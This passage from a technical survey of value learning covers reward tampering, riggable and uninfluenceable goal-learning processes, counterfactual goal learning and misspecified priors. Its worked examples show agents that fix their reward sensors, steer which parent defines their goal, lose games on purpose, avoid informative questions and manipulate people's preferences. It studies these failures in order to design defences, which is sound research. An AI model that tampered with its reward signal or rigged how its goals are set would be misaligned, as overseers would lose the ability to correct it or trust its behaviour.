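which is the expected observed reward. The proof needs only that some function in the pool assigns r to s, since otherwise Bayes' rule would divide by zero. So an agent can keep a pool of utility functions, update it by Bayes' rule and score the future by its later beliefs, and still have every incentive to tamper that a reinforcement learner has.

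The chess-playing agent that planned to lose and fix its sensor at +1 reasons this way. It considers two possible utility functions. The first, with prior probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, with prior probability 1/3, assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position.

### Comparing the two sets of beliefs

The remedy is to allow only consistency-preserving actions, those for which B and C assign the same probability to every possible reward in every state that might follow. C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the functions that assign r to s. The designers only need to query the agent's probabilities, so they can apply the constraint even if its world model is a neural network they can't interpret.

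In a lost game, C assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of +1. The table compares these probabilities with those the agent would forecast under different sensor settings.

| Sensor in a lost game | Forecast of −1 | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of +1 | Matches C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Fixed at +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
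| Signs reversed | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No |

Everitt and Hutter write that the last two settings also preserve consistency. This is true in the neutral position, where both functions predict 0, but false in a lost game by their own definition. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

The theorem itself takes two lines. For a permitted action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s), and the posterior the agent expects in state s is

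Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

where the sums run over rewards. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, except that it has to hold separately in each state the action could lead to. Putting it into the formula for value gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) Σ C(u) u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears. In the chess example, losing is worth −1/3 under any permitted setting of the sensor, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn, because it could identify the correct function with certainty from an honest reward in a lost game, but it can't expect the evidence to favor one function over the other.

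The constraint doesn't rule out every kind of tampering. If the two functions had equal priors, a sensor with its signs reversed would give −1 and +1 probabilities of 1/2 each, as C does. The constraint would therefore allow the agent to reverse its sensor, and the agent would then draw the wrong conclusion from every lost game. In terms that Armstrong and colleagues later introduced, a learning process can be unriggable, meaning that no action can shift its average result, without being uninfluenceable.

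The agent gains nothing from such a reversal in a single step, but a lack of incentive doesn't rule out accidents or interference by someone else. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors are accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them, since tampering usually takes effort. They also need this assumption to justify treating the observed reward as the inner reward. The agent has no incentive to make the two differ, so they remain equal, and the agent learns the same thing from the observed reward as it would from the inner reward.

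### Where the matching prior comes from

The constraint works only if B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which Everitt and Hutter assume. If they don't agree, the constraint can treat accurate evidence as tampering. This happens with the agent that knows its programmer will say "cake" but is still split evenly between cake and death. Its forecast gives that answer a probability of 1, while its beliefs about the goal give it 0.5. The constraint would forbid the agent to ask, and it would go on to kill three people. Armstrong's condition would instead make it update its beliefs about the goal. Restricting the agent's actions therefore doesn't remove the need to get those beliefs right.

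Everitt and Hutter sketch two ways to get a matching pair. The first starts from the forecasts. The designers find a few states in which they are sure that the sensor is accurate, perhaps by running the agent in a controlled setting, and look up the agent's forecast of the reward in each. Since C must give the same probabilities, each forecast yields an equation for the prior. In the chess example, a lost game with an accurate sensor and a forecast of 2/3 for −1 and 1/3 for +1 is enough to determine the prior. The neutral position would be useless, because both utility functions predict the same reward there. With more utility functions, the designers have to solve a system of linear equations, and they need at least as many states with an accurate sensor as the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards.

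The second way is to build the forecasts from the prior, which requires the designers to specify how the sensor alters the reward in every state. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings. Designers who could do it would hardly need the constraint, since they could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly.

They tested the first method in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3 or always show +3. There were seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions, with more prior probability on the simpler ones. The agent could go directly to any state.

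The reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor showed +3. The constrained agent first recovered the prior with high precision from its forecasts in two honest states, then chose among the permitted states. Under most parameter settings, the permitted states were exactly those with an honest sensor. States in which the sensor reversed the signs usually failed the test because the prior was asymmetric.

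This confirms the algebra for a case where the pool is finite and contains the correct function, the agent knows where each action leads, and someone has picked out two honest states that together can identify the prior. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if no prior over the pool fits the forecasts exactly, if the pool is infinite, or if B and C agree only approximately.

The filter that Opryshko and colleagues built for ordinary reinforcement learners also needs a trustworthy starting point, namely some experience without hacking. In their robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it seldom triggered the hack. They also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never wrong by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. They can't promise that ε will be small, but Everitt and Hutter's constraint still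 lacks a guarantee of this kind.

Everitt and Hutter expect their method to extend to other kinds of evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers people's goals from their actions, and in one form of apprenticeship learning, it asks them what to do. In both cases the agent could tamper with its senses so that the evidence points to an easier goal, but it could also compare its forecast of the evidence with what its beliefs about the goal imply.

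Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers one action followed by one reward. With more steps, a sensor that the agent altered at the first step would still supply the agent's rewards at the second, when the agent might have more to gain from what it had come to believe. Everitt and Hutter describe extending the theorem to many steps as the natural next task.

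## Which ways of learning a goal cannot be steered?

In their 2020 paper on learning a reward function online, Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that learns its goal while acting over many steps. They look for properties of the learning rule that would stop the agent from steering the learning towards a convenient goal.

They define a learning process as any rule that gives each candidate goal a probability after each complete history, written P₂(U | z) in Dewey's notation. They call the candidates reward functions, but each one scores a complete history, so here they count as utility functions. An earlier outline of the work, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, notes that the results carry over easily to agents that maximise expected utility. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under Dewey's rule. The definition is broad enough to include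 rules that can hardly be called learning, such as "the goal is whatever words are on this sheet of paper" for an agent that has a pen and can write on the paper.

### One rule, three priors

The paper's main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. She can ask her mother or her father. Either will give a definite answer, and she will accept the first answer she hears as final. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so she will get a reward of 10 if her goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine.

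This learning rule never changes in the example. What changes is the child's prior over what her parents would say.

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
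| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected result of learning. Under the first prior, the child picks her career by picking a parent, and she will pick her mother.

A process is unriggable if the expected result is the same under every policy. Under the second prior, the child can't make "banker" any more likely. But in half of the possible cases her parents disagree, and then which parent she asks determines her career.

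A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment. Under the third prior, there is a fact about which career her parents favour, and asking either of them reveals it.

Under this rule, the probabilities of the two cases in which the parents disagree determine whether the learning process can be rigged or influenced. The process is unriggable if the two probabilities are equal, and uninfluenceable if both are zero.

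### The definitions in symbols

Let A(z) be the weighted average of the candidate utility functions after a complete history z:

A(z) = Σ P₂(U | z) U

A(z) is itself a utility function. If the child has heard "banker", it is the banker function, and if she has heard nothing, it might be half the banker function plus half the doctor function. The process is unriggable if, for every history so far h, the sum

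Σ P(z | h, π) A(z)

is the same for every policy π. When no candidate is a mixture of the others, this means that the agent can't change the probability it should expect to give to any of them. It is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, extended to whole policies.

The definition of uninfluenceable brings in the environment, μ, which determines how likely each observation is after each history and action. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule Q(U | μ), giving the probability of each goal in each environment, such that for every U and z

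P₂(U | z) = Σ Q(U | μ) P(μ | z)

with the sum running over environments. So the agent uses its history only to work out which environment it is in, and Q then fixes the goal.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's expected final probability for U is Σ P(z | h, π) Σ Q(U | μ) P(μ | z). By conservation of expected evidence, the agent's probability for each environment stays the same on average whatever it does, so the sum equals Σ Q(U | μ) P(μ | h), which doesn't contain π.

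The value of a policy then takes a familiar form:

V(π) = Σ P(μ) Σ Q(U | μ) Σ P(z | μ, π) U(z)

The policy appears only in the last factor, as it did for a value learner with a single joint distribution over histories and goals.

The second prior in the table fails this test. Suppose a suitable Q exists, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks her mother and hears "banker", she becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so Q must give banking probability 1 there. If she instead asks her father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning gives medicine probability 1 in the same environment, which contradicts the first result.

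The terms are not entirely settled. Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to the definition of unriggable.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still allow the agent to do something absurd. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for white not to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides.

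The process is unriggable, because each goal has probability one half whether or not the agent makes the swap. But after a swap, the agent's goal is always for its own side to lose. Suppose, ignoring draws, that it wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99 in 100 when it tries to lose. Leaving the goals alone is worth 0.5 and swapping them is worth 0.99, so it swaps them and loses on purpose.

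The agent has changed which goal goes with which situation without making either goal more probable. The definition of unriggable concerns only averages, so it doesn't rule this out. Everitt and Hutter's constraint has the same flaw, since it allows a sensor with its signs reversed.

### How close are the two properties?

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same average utility function A(z) after every history. Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

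*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post, illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the probabilities are the same as when all four pairs of answers were equally likely. But the process is now uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact, the ghost's opinion, whichever parent she asks.

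The equivalence is limited because the theorem matches only the average of the utility functions, so the new process may have to use different ones. One solution for the parents keeps the original four environments but uses three utility functions that were not among the original candidates. It assigns twice the banker function where both parents would say "banker", twice the doctor function where both would say "doctor", and a function that is always zero where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child considers twice the banker function and the zero function equally likely, and they average to the banker function.

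The new process may also need environments that can't exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whom to ask, and she then sees both notes. She now knows which environment she is in, so averaging can't hide the conflict between the parents. The theorem still holds, but only if we add twelve environments in which her choice changes what her parents have already written.

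The chess player can also be matched in this way. Suppose a second agent believes that its goal is fixed, for example that white should win, and that pressing the swap button changes how the coin will land. If the coin would have landed heads, pressing the button makes this agent play black, and it can then let white win. It sees the same probabilities as the original agent and has a good reason, given its beliefs, to press the button. So matching an uninfluenceable process doesn't improve the original agent's behaviour in the real world, where the button has no effect on the coin.

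The follow-up post adds that a process that is unriggable but influenceable tends to become riggable when the agent learns more. Suppose the child finds her mother's diary, and the chance that her mother will say "banker" rises to 0.8, while her father's chance stays at 0.5. Asking her mother is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking her father 5.5, so the process is now riggable. If she had found the ghost's diary instead, both chances would have risen together. A process that stays unriggable whatever the agent learns is uninfluenceable.

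### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead the agent to choose something worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother loses her 1 point whichever career she ends up with. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet asking her father scores higher on both functions, with 10 rather than 9 on the banker function and 1 rather than 0 on the doctor function.

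Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another if, under every candidate utility function, every history the first could produce scores lower than every history the second could produce.

They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it acts optimally. If it did, each candidate would have a threshold that every history under the better policy exceeds and every history under the agent's policy falls below. Because the process is unriggable, the average of these thresholds, weighted by the probability the agent expects to give each candidate in the end, is the same for both policies. The better policy is worth more than this average and the agent's policy is worth less, so the agent's policy isn't optimal.

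For riggable processes, the result is that each is one relabelling away from such a loss. A relabelling replaces the candidate utility functions with others and leaves the rest of the rule alone, so that whatever evidence used to point to an old function now points to its replacement. It must also respect mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The proof builds a suitable relabelling, which looks like this for the child whose parents are sure to disagree:

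| Utility function | Value if she asks her mother | Value if she asks her father |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "banker" | 1 | 2 |
| Replaces "doctor" | −1 | 0 |

If she asks her mother, she adopts the first function and gets 1. If she asks her father, she adopts the second and gets 0. She therefore asks her mother, even though both functions give one more point for asking her father.

Whether a riggable agent will needlessly give up value depends on the candidates it has, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular one will. But if such an agent behaves sensibly, its learning rule is not the reason, and changing the candidates could end the good behaviour.

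### What would the evidence have been?

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They introduce the method with three instructions to a new agent about a utility function in an envelope.

If the agent is to maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent cannot change the past. If it is to maximise the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. If it is to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

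The general construction uses a fixed default policy, π₀, which the designers choose. For each environment, the agent works out which histories π₀ would produce and what the original learning process would conclude from each. The average of those conclusions gives the probability of each goal in that environment:

Q(U | μ) = Σ P(z | μ, π₀) P₂(U | z)

The agent's real policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. The agent's real actions matter only because they help it find out which environment it is in.

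In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds world, a safe default policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that, under this policy, the user would have set the reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions for current-reward-function agents, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

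They see a practical advantage in the counterfactual construction over direct learning, which needs the designers to specify how the user's behaviour depends on the intended goal. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how the user changes the reward function, as long as the user's behaviour follows stable rules that also hold in the hypothetical case. But the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase and its owner tells it to care about vases. If the default policy would have kept the robot in its charging dock, the owner would have had no reason to mention vases, so the robot may ignore the instruction.

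The designers' choice of π₀ can also decide the goal. When the child's parents disagree, she becomes a banker if the default is to ask her mother and a doctor if it is to ask her father. The child can no longer choose between these careers, so the designers have to when they choose π₀.

In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues give a purely algebraic way to make a learning process unriggable. After each action, it adds a correction to the candidate utility functions that restores their earlier average. Suppose one action always makes U the goal, while another lets a fair coin choose between U and V. If the first action is the default, then after the second action the corrected goal is 1½U − ½V if the coin picks U and ½U + ½V if it picks V. These average to U, but the first gives the agent an unwanted incentive to do badly at V.

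### Four cases in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid four squares wide and three high. A robot starts in the middle row with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Directly north is a pile of money, worth 10 if its goal is banking, and directly south is a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal is medicine. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the money or the stethoscope or walks into a wall. It learns its goal from the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it remains evenly split between the two goals.

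They compared a standard agent, which uses this rule directly, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go east three times. That policy reaches the mother and then ends the episode, so for the counterfactual agent the correct goal is whatever the mother would say. They also scored both agents against the mother's answer. They trained each agent by Q-learning 1,000 times in each setup.

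| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

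In the first case, the robot's prior already makes it certain what its mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent takes five turns, because its rule doesn't let it become certain of banking until it has heard the answer. The four extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4 under either goal, which is a small example of a certain loss.

The second case is more serious. Both parents would say "doctor", but the standard agent stays evenly split unless it asks. It calculates an expected reward of 4.9 for taking the money (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn), but only 0.7 for asking its father and fetching the stethoscope. So it avoids the question and takes the money, which has no value for a doctor. This is another example of the cake-or-death problem, and here an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policy by trial and error.

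In the third case, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 for "banker" and 0.7 for "doctor", an average of 5.2. But half the time the parents disagree, and then it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers the true average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and gets 5.0.

This third result depends on treating the mother as correct. If the experimenters had counted the father's answer instead, the standard agent would have scored the full 5.2. The result still shows that an unriggable process lets the agent choose its source for reasons unrelated to which source is right, such as a shorter walk. The first two results don't depend on which parent is treated as correct, because the detour is a waste under either goal in the first case and the parents agree in the second.

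In the fourth case, the process is uninfluenceable and the two agents are effectively the same. Both ask the father, since he will give the same answer as the mother.

The grid has 12 locations and the agent has three possible states of belief, so there are only 36 situations to learn about. The counterfactual agent is also given the correct hypothetical and doesn't have to infer it. The experiments confirm that the pathologies appear in trained agents, but they don't test whether an agent could work out what people would have said in a complicated environment.

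### Fixing the rule in advance

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that requiring their two properties has drawbacks. If people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it is almost certainly riggable, because what they decide to change will depend on what the agent does. Designers therefore have to get a great deal right beforehand. They also have to define the rule's terms in a way the agent can apply to its raw observations. A rule about asking a parent, for example, needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues set that problem aside, and suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

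Small changes to an agent's abilities can also undo the guarantee. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is rewarded for letting users into the hidden part of a forum if they know the password. If the bot can only ask users to type in the password and check what they enter, it can't influence who has the right to enter. But if it can write its own messages, it has a reason to tell users the password in the message that is supposed to ask for it.

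Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to leave some room to correct an agent. The agent could learn its goal through an uninfluenceable process and plan as if that process would never change, like the change-ignoring agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world. It would then have no reason to resist a change to the process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that returns the current reward function. The process together with all its possible modifications might well still be riggable, but the agent wouldn't plan to exploit this.

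### Is there a fact to learn?

An uninfluenceable process needs something in the environment to learn about. *Uninfluenceable agents* gave an early version of the definition, which required that all uncertainty about the goal come from uncertainty about the initial state of the world. In the comments, readers argued about whether human values meet this requirement. One reader imagined a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist thinks the requirement is obvious, because standard value learning methods already treat people's values as fixed from the start. The pessimist replies that people's ultimate values don't exist at the start and take shape through reflection over time.

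Another reader answered that the values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. The discussion ended with a distinction between everyday preferences, such as having a nice time and staying in control of one's AI systems, and preferences about the long-run future of the universe. Everyday preferences plausibly exist when the agent starts work, but coherent preferences about the long-run future may exist only at the end of a long process of reflection. If the agent can affect that process, it may have nothing to learn that is beyond its influence.

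Even where there is a fact, the definition doesn't require it to be the right one. One reader of the 2020 paper gave the example of a process that assigns probability 1, whatever happens, to the goal of making the teacher smile as much as possible. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that goal, but the agent has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

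A designer can turn a riggable process into an uninfluenceable one without changing the agent's behaviour. For the child whose parents are sure to disagree, the designer can define a single utility function that equals the banker function in any history where she hears "banker" and the doctor function in any history where she hears "doctor", and give it probability 1. She is no longer uncertain about her goal, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable, but she will still go to her mother to hear "banker". The theorems therefore help only a designer who has already separated what the agent is to learn from how it should act on it.

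### Later work

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the goal is fixed. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score each showing at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps left, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

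One way to keep the system from influencing its goal is to use only Bob's initial preferences. The system then leaves him alone if he has no interest in conspiracies at the start. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy material so that he stays one, even though he would recover if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight notions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change, and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

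*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that a system will shape the preferences it learns from, and proposes limits on how it does so. The limits come from meta-preferences, people's preferences about how their own preferences may change. Meta-preferences restrict the policies the system may use, for example by limiting how far it can shift someone's beliefs, but they don't set its reward. This approach gives up the guarantee that the system can't affect its goal, and its result depends on whether the meta-preferences are themselves safe from influence.

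Another line of work replaces the agent with a system that only makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes such a system and proposes "consequence-invariant training", which takes no signal from the real-world effects of the system's predictions. The designers must not choose between saved versions of the system by comparing their errors after deployment, because that could favour a version that makes the world easier to predict.

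*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) attributes the approach to Bengio and colleagues and describes a feature that resembles the counterfactual construction. When the system predicts what will follow one of its own reports, it treats the report as imposed from outside and infers nothing from its having been made. For example, a report that a bank will fail would ordinarily suggest that the bank was already in trouble. The system does not make that inference, so the report can affect its forecast only through what people do after reading it.

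The predictor has no policy to optimise, so if training succeeds, it has no reason to steer what it learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this holds for a perfectly honest predictor, but real training does not produce a perfect one. The paper treats as a separate question whether training could produce a dangerous predictor along the way.

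## Where does the prior over utility functions come from, and what if it is wrong?

A value learner never observes the correct utility function, so its designers have to supply the prior and the likelihood, as Everitt and colleagues note. More data can't replace these choices. For example, the earlier agent that holds up a diamond and watches for a nod could have a counterpart with the labels swapped. This second agent has a prior of 0.3 for diamonds, and it expects supervisors who want diamonds to nod 40 per cent of the time and those who want rocks to nod 90 per cent of the time. Both agents expect a nod with probability 0.75, and they assign the same probability to every longer series of nods and frowns. Yet after one nod, the probability that the supervisor wants diamonds is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.16 for the second.

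No number of nods can show which agent is right. Nor would it settle the question if the supervisor said "I want diamonds", because each agent also needs a likelihood to interpret that evidence. The designers have to decide which agent is right, and they can get this wrong in several ways.

### The right goal is missing from the pool

Bayes' rule moves probability between the functions in the pool but can't add one. Suppose the supervisor wants rubies, which appear in neither function, and is indifferent to diamonds, so nods at them half the time. For the first agent, each frown favours rocks by six to one, while each nod favours diamonds by only nine to four. After five nods and five frowns, it gives rocks a probability of 0.98. The responses fit neither hypothesis well, but they fit rocks better, and on average further responses make the agent surer. By then it expects to gain almost nothing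 from asking again, and it has little reason to listen if the supervisor objects to the rocks.

A bigger pool of candidate utility functions helps only if the right one is in it. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) doubts that a utility function inferred from choices is the right form for human values. In a test called Less Is More, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who treats every choice as a preference would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

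Sotala also points out that a record of past preferences doesn't show how to extend them to new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Someone who knew that people had favoured the old rule, but not why, could not have predicted or justified the change.

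These objections apply more strongly to the likelihood than to Dewey's pool of utility functions. Each function scores a whole history, so one could assign a high value to an addict's recovery whatever the addict chose along the way. But an agent that interprets every choice as a preference would give that function a low probability.

### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

To infer a goal from behaviour, an agent needs a theory of how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model this process as a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy and captures all of a person's rationality and biases. They assume the agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help it.

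"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour.

Suppose an agent watches a person load diamonds ten times in a row. It starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and it considers two planners, or ways the person might act on that goal. A competent person loads what they want nine times in ten, and a perverse one does so one time in ten. If the agent thinks the two planners are equally likely, its probability that the person wants diamonds stays at exactly 0.5, because a competent person who wants diamonds behaves the same way as a perverse person who wants rocks. If it gives the competent planner a probability of 0.99, its probability that the person wants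 diamonds rises towards 0.99 but never passes it, however many loads it watches.

In symbols, the likelihood of a policy π given a reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners p. Without P(p), the likelihood is undefined.

In much of machine learning, preferring simple hypotheses avoids this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here because several absurd explanations are among the simplest.

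| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| The true planner, fed the negative of its input | The negative of the true reward function |

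Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The first three contain little else, so they are close to the minimum length. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is about as long, but an agent that adopted it would work against everything the person wants.

The realistic explanation is probably longer than the first three, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other results also assume that length is measured in a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation the shortest.

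One objection is that people work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, for instance about what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones, together with enough data, would let a machine work out people's goals too.

### A planner that is only roughly right

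Most work on inferring goals from behaviour assumes a planner, usually some form of noisy rationality in which the person picks better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what can go wrong even with this assumption. The first difficulty is that several reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. Combining observations from different environments can reduce this ambiguity, but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

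The second difficulty is that every practical model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes ten days in a row, and the agent models people as noisily rational, with a difference in value of 1 between buying and not buying. Under this model, someone who wants to smoke buys on a given day with probability 0.73, and someone who wants to quit buys with probability 0.27. If the agent treats the ten purchases as independent, they favour wanting to smoke by about 22,000 to one, so the agent mistakes a repeated lapse for overwhelming evidence of a preference.

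Some researchers have built more realistic models of behaviour, one allowing for people who weigh the immediate future too heavily and another for people who dislike risk. Skalse and Abate report that a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors when the model was better. Learning the model from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into serious practical problems.

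The agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a guest takes tea because the coffee machine is broken, but the agent thinks the machine works, it will infer that the guest prefers tea. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates the exact conditions under which each common model tolerates error, and Skalse and Abate extend that analysis. They think it is unrealistic to expect an error-free model. Error matters more when the agent has to act on what a person really wants than when it only has to imitate them, since the wrong reward function may still produce the right behaviour.

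### Utility functions have no common scale

Even if the pool contains the right utility function and the likelihood is good, the functions still need a common scale. Dewey's rule adds up values from different functions, so a point under one counts as much as a point under another, but a person's preferences don't determine how the functions should be scaled relative to each other. Rescaling one function changes its influence on the total, and so can change what the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann call rescaling unproblematic because multiplying a function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but that argument only works for an agent with a single function.

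In the earlier example of the guest, an agent that couldn't ask served tea because its expected utility was 3.2, against 2 for coffee. If we double every value in the coffee function, the expected utility of coffee rises to 4 and the agent serves coffee, even though the guest's tastes haven't changed.

When a single joint distribution covers histories and goals, each utility function's prior and scale affect the agent's choices only through their product. Doubling the coffee function therefore has the same effect as raising its prior from 0.2 to one third. A designer who sets the priors carefully but ignores the scales has not controlled how much weight each function gets in the agent's choices.

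Adding a constant to one of the functions doesn't change which policy this kind of agent prefers, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. It does affect an agent that can influence what it learns. The child who asked her mother because banking was worth 10 and medicine only 1 would have no reason to prefer asking either parent if someone added 9 to the doctor function.

Designers could adopt a convention, such as stretching every function to run from 0 to 1 or giving them all the same standard deviation, but different conventions can lead to different choices. Suppose the drinks are tea, coffee, cocoa and juice. With probability 0.48 the guest wants only tea, and with probability 0.52 the guest wants coffee or cocoa equally and nothing else. If both functions run from 0 to 1, coffee has a higher expected utility than tea, 0.52 to 0.48. If both have a standard deviation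 of 1 across the four drinks, tea has the higher expected utility, 1.11 to 1.04, because the function that assigns value to only one drink is stretched more. Philosophers face the same problem when they try to weigh rival ethical theories.

### A goal that the evidence cannot refute

The pool may also contain the function "maximise the signal", which fits untampered data as well as the intended goal does.

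Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the signal goal and 0.95 to the task goal. Doing the task is worth 10 under both goals, because it also produces a good reading. Tampering is worth 0 under the task goal and K under the signal goal. The expected utility is then 10 for the task and 0.05K for tampering, so the agent does better by tampering when K is greater than 200. Observing more untampered data doesn't help, because it doesn't change the 0.05 probability. K may well be large, since an agent that controls the signal could hold it at its maximum for the rest of its lifetime.

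Limits on utility can change the result, depending on how the designers impose them.

| Limit on utility | Value of the task | Most that tampering can be worth | When tampering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No maximum | K above 200 |
| No function may exceed 1,000 | 10 | 50 | K above 200 |
| No function may exceed 100 | 10 | 5 | Never |
| Each function rescaled so that the best it can get is 1 | At least 0.95 | 0.05 | Never |

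The last row assumes that 10 is the best the agent could achieve under the task goal, and that K is at least 10. If the task goal runs up to 1,000 but the agent can manage only 10, then after rescaling with a large K, honest work is worth about 0.01 and tampering is worth 0.05. With these probabilities, this kind of limit protects the sensor only when honest work achieves more than about 5 per cent of the maximum. An ambitious goal on which the agent can make little progress is therefore riskier than a modest one it can finish.

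### Agents that test what their reward means

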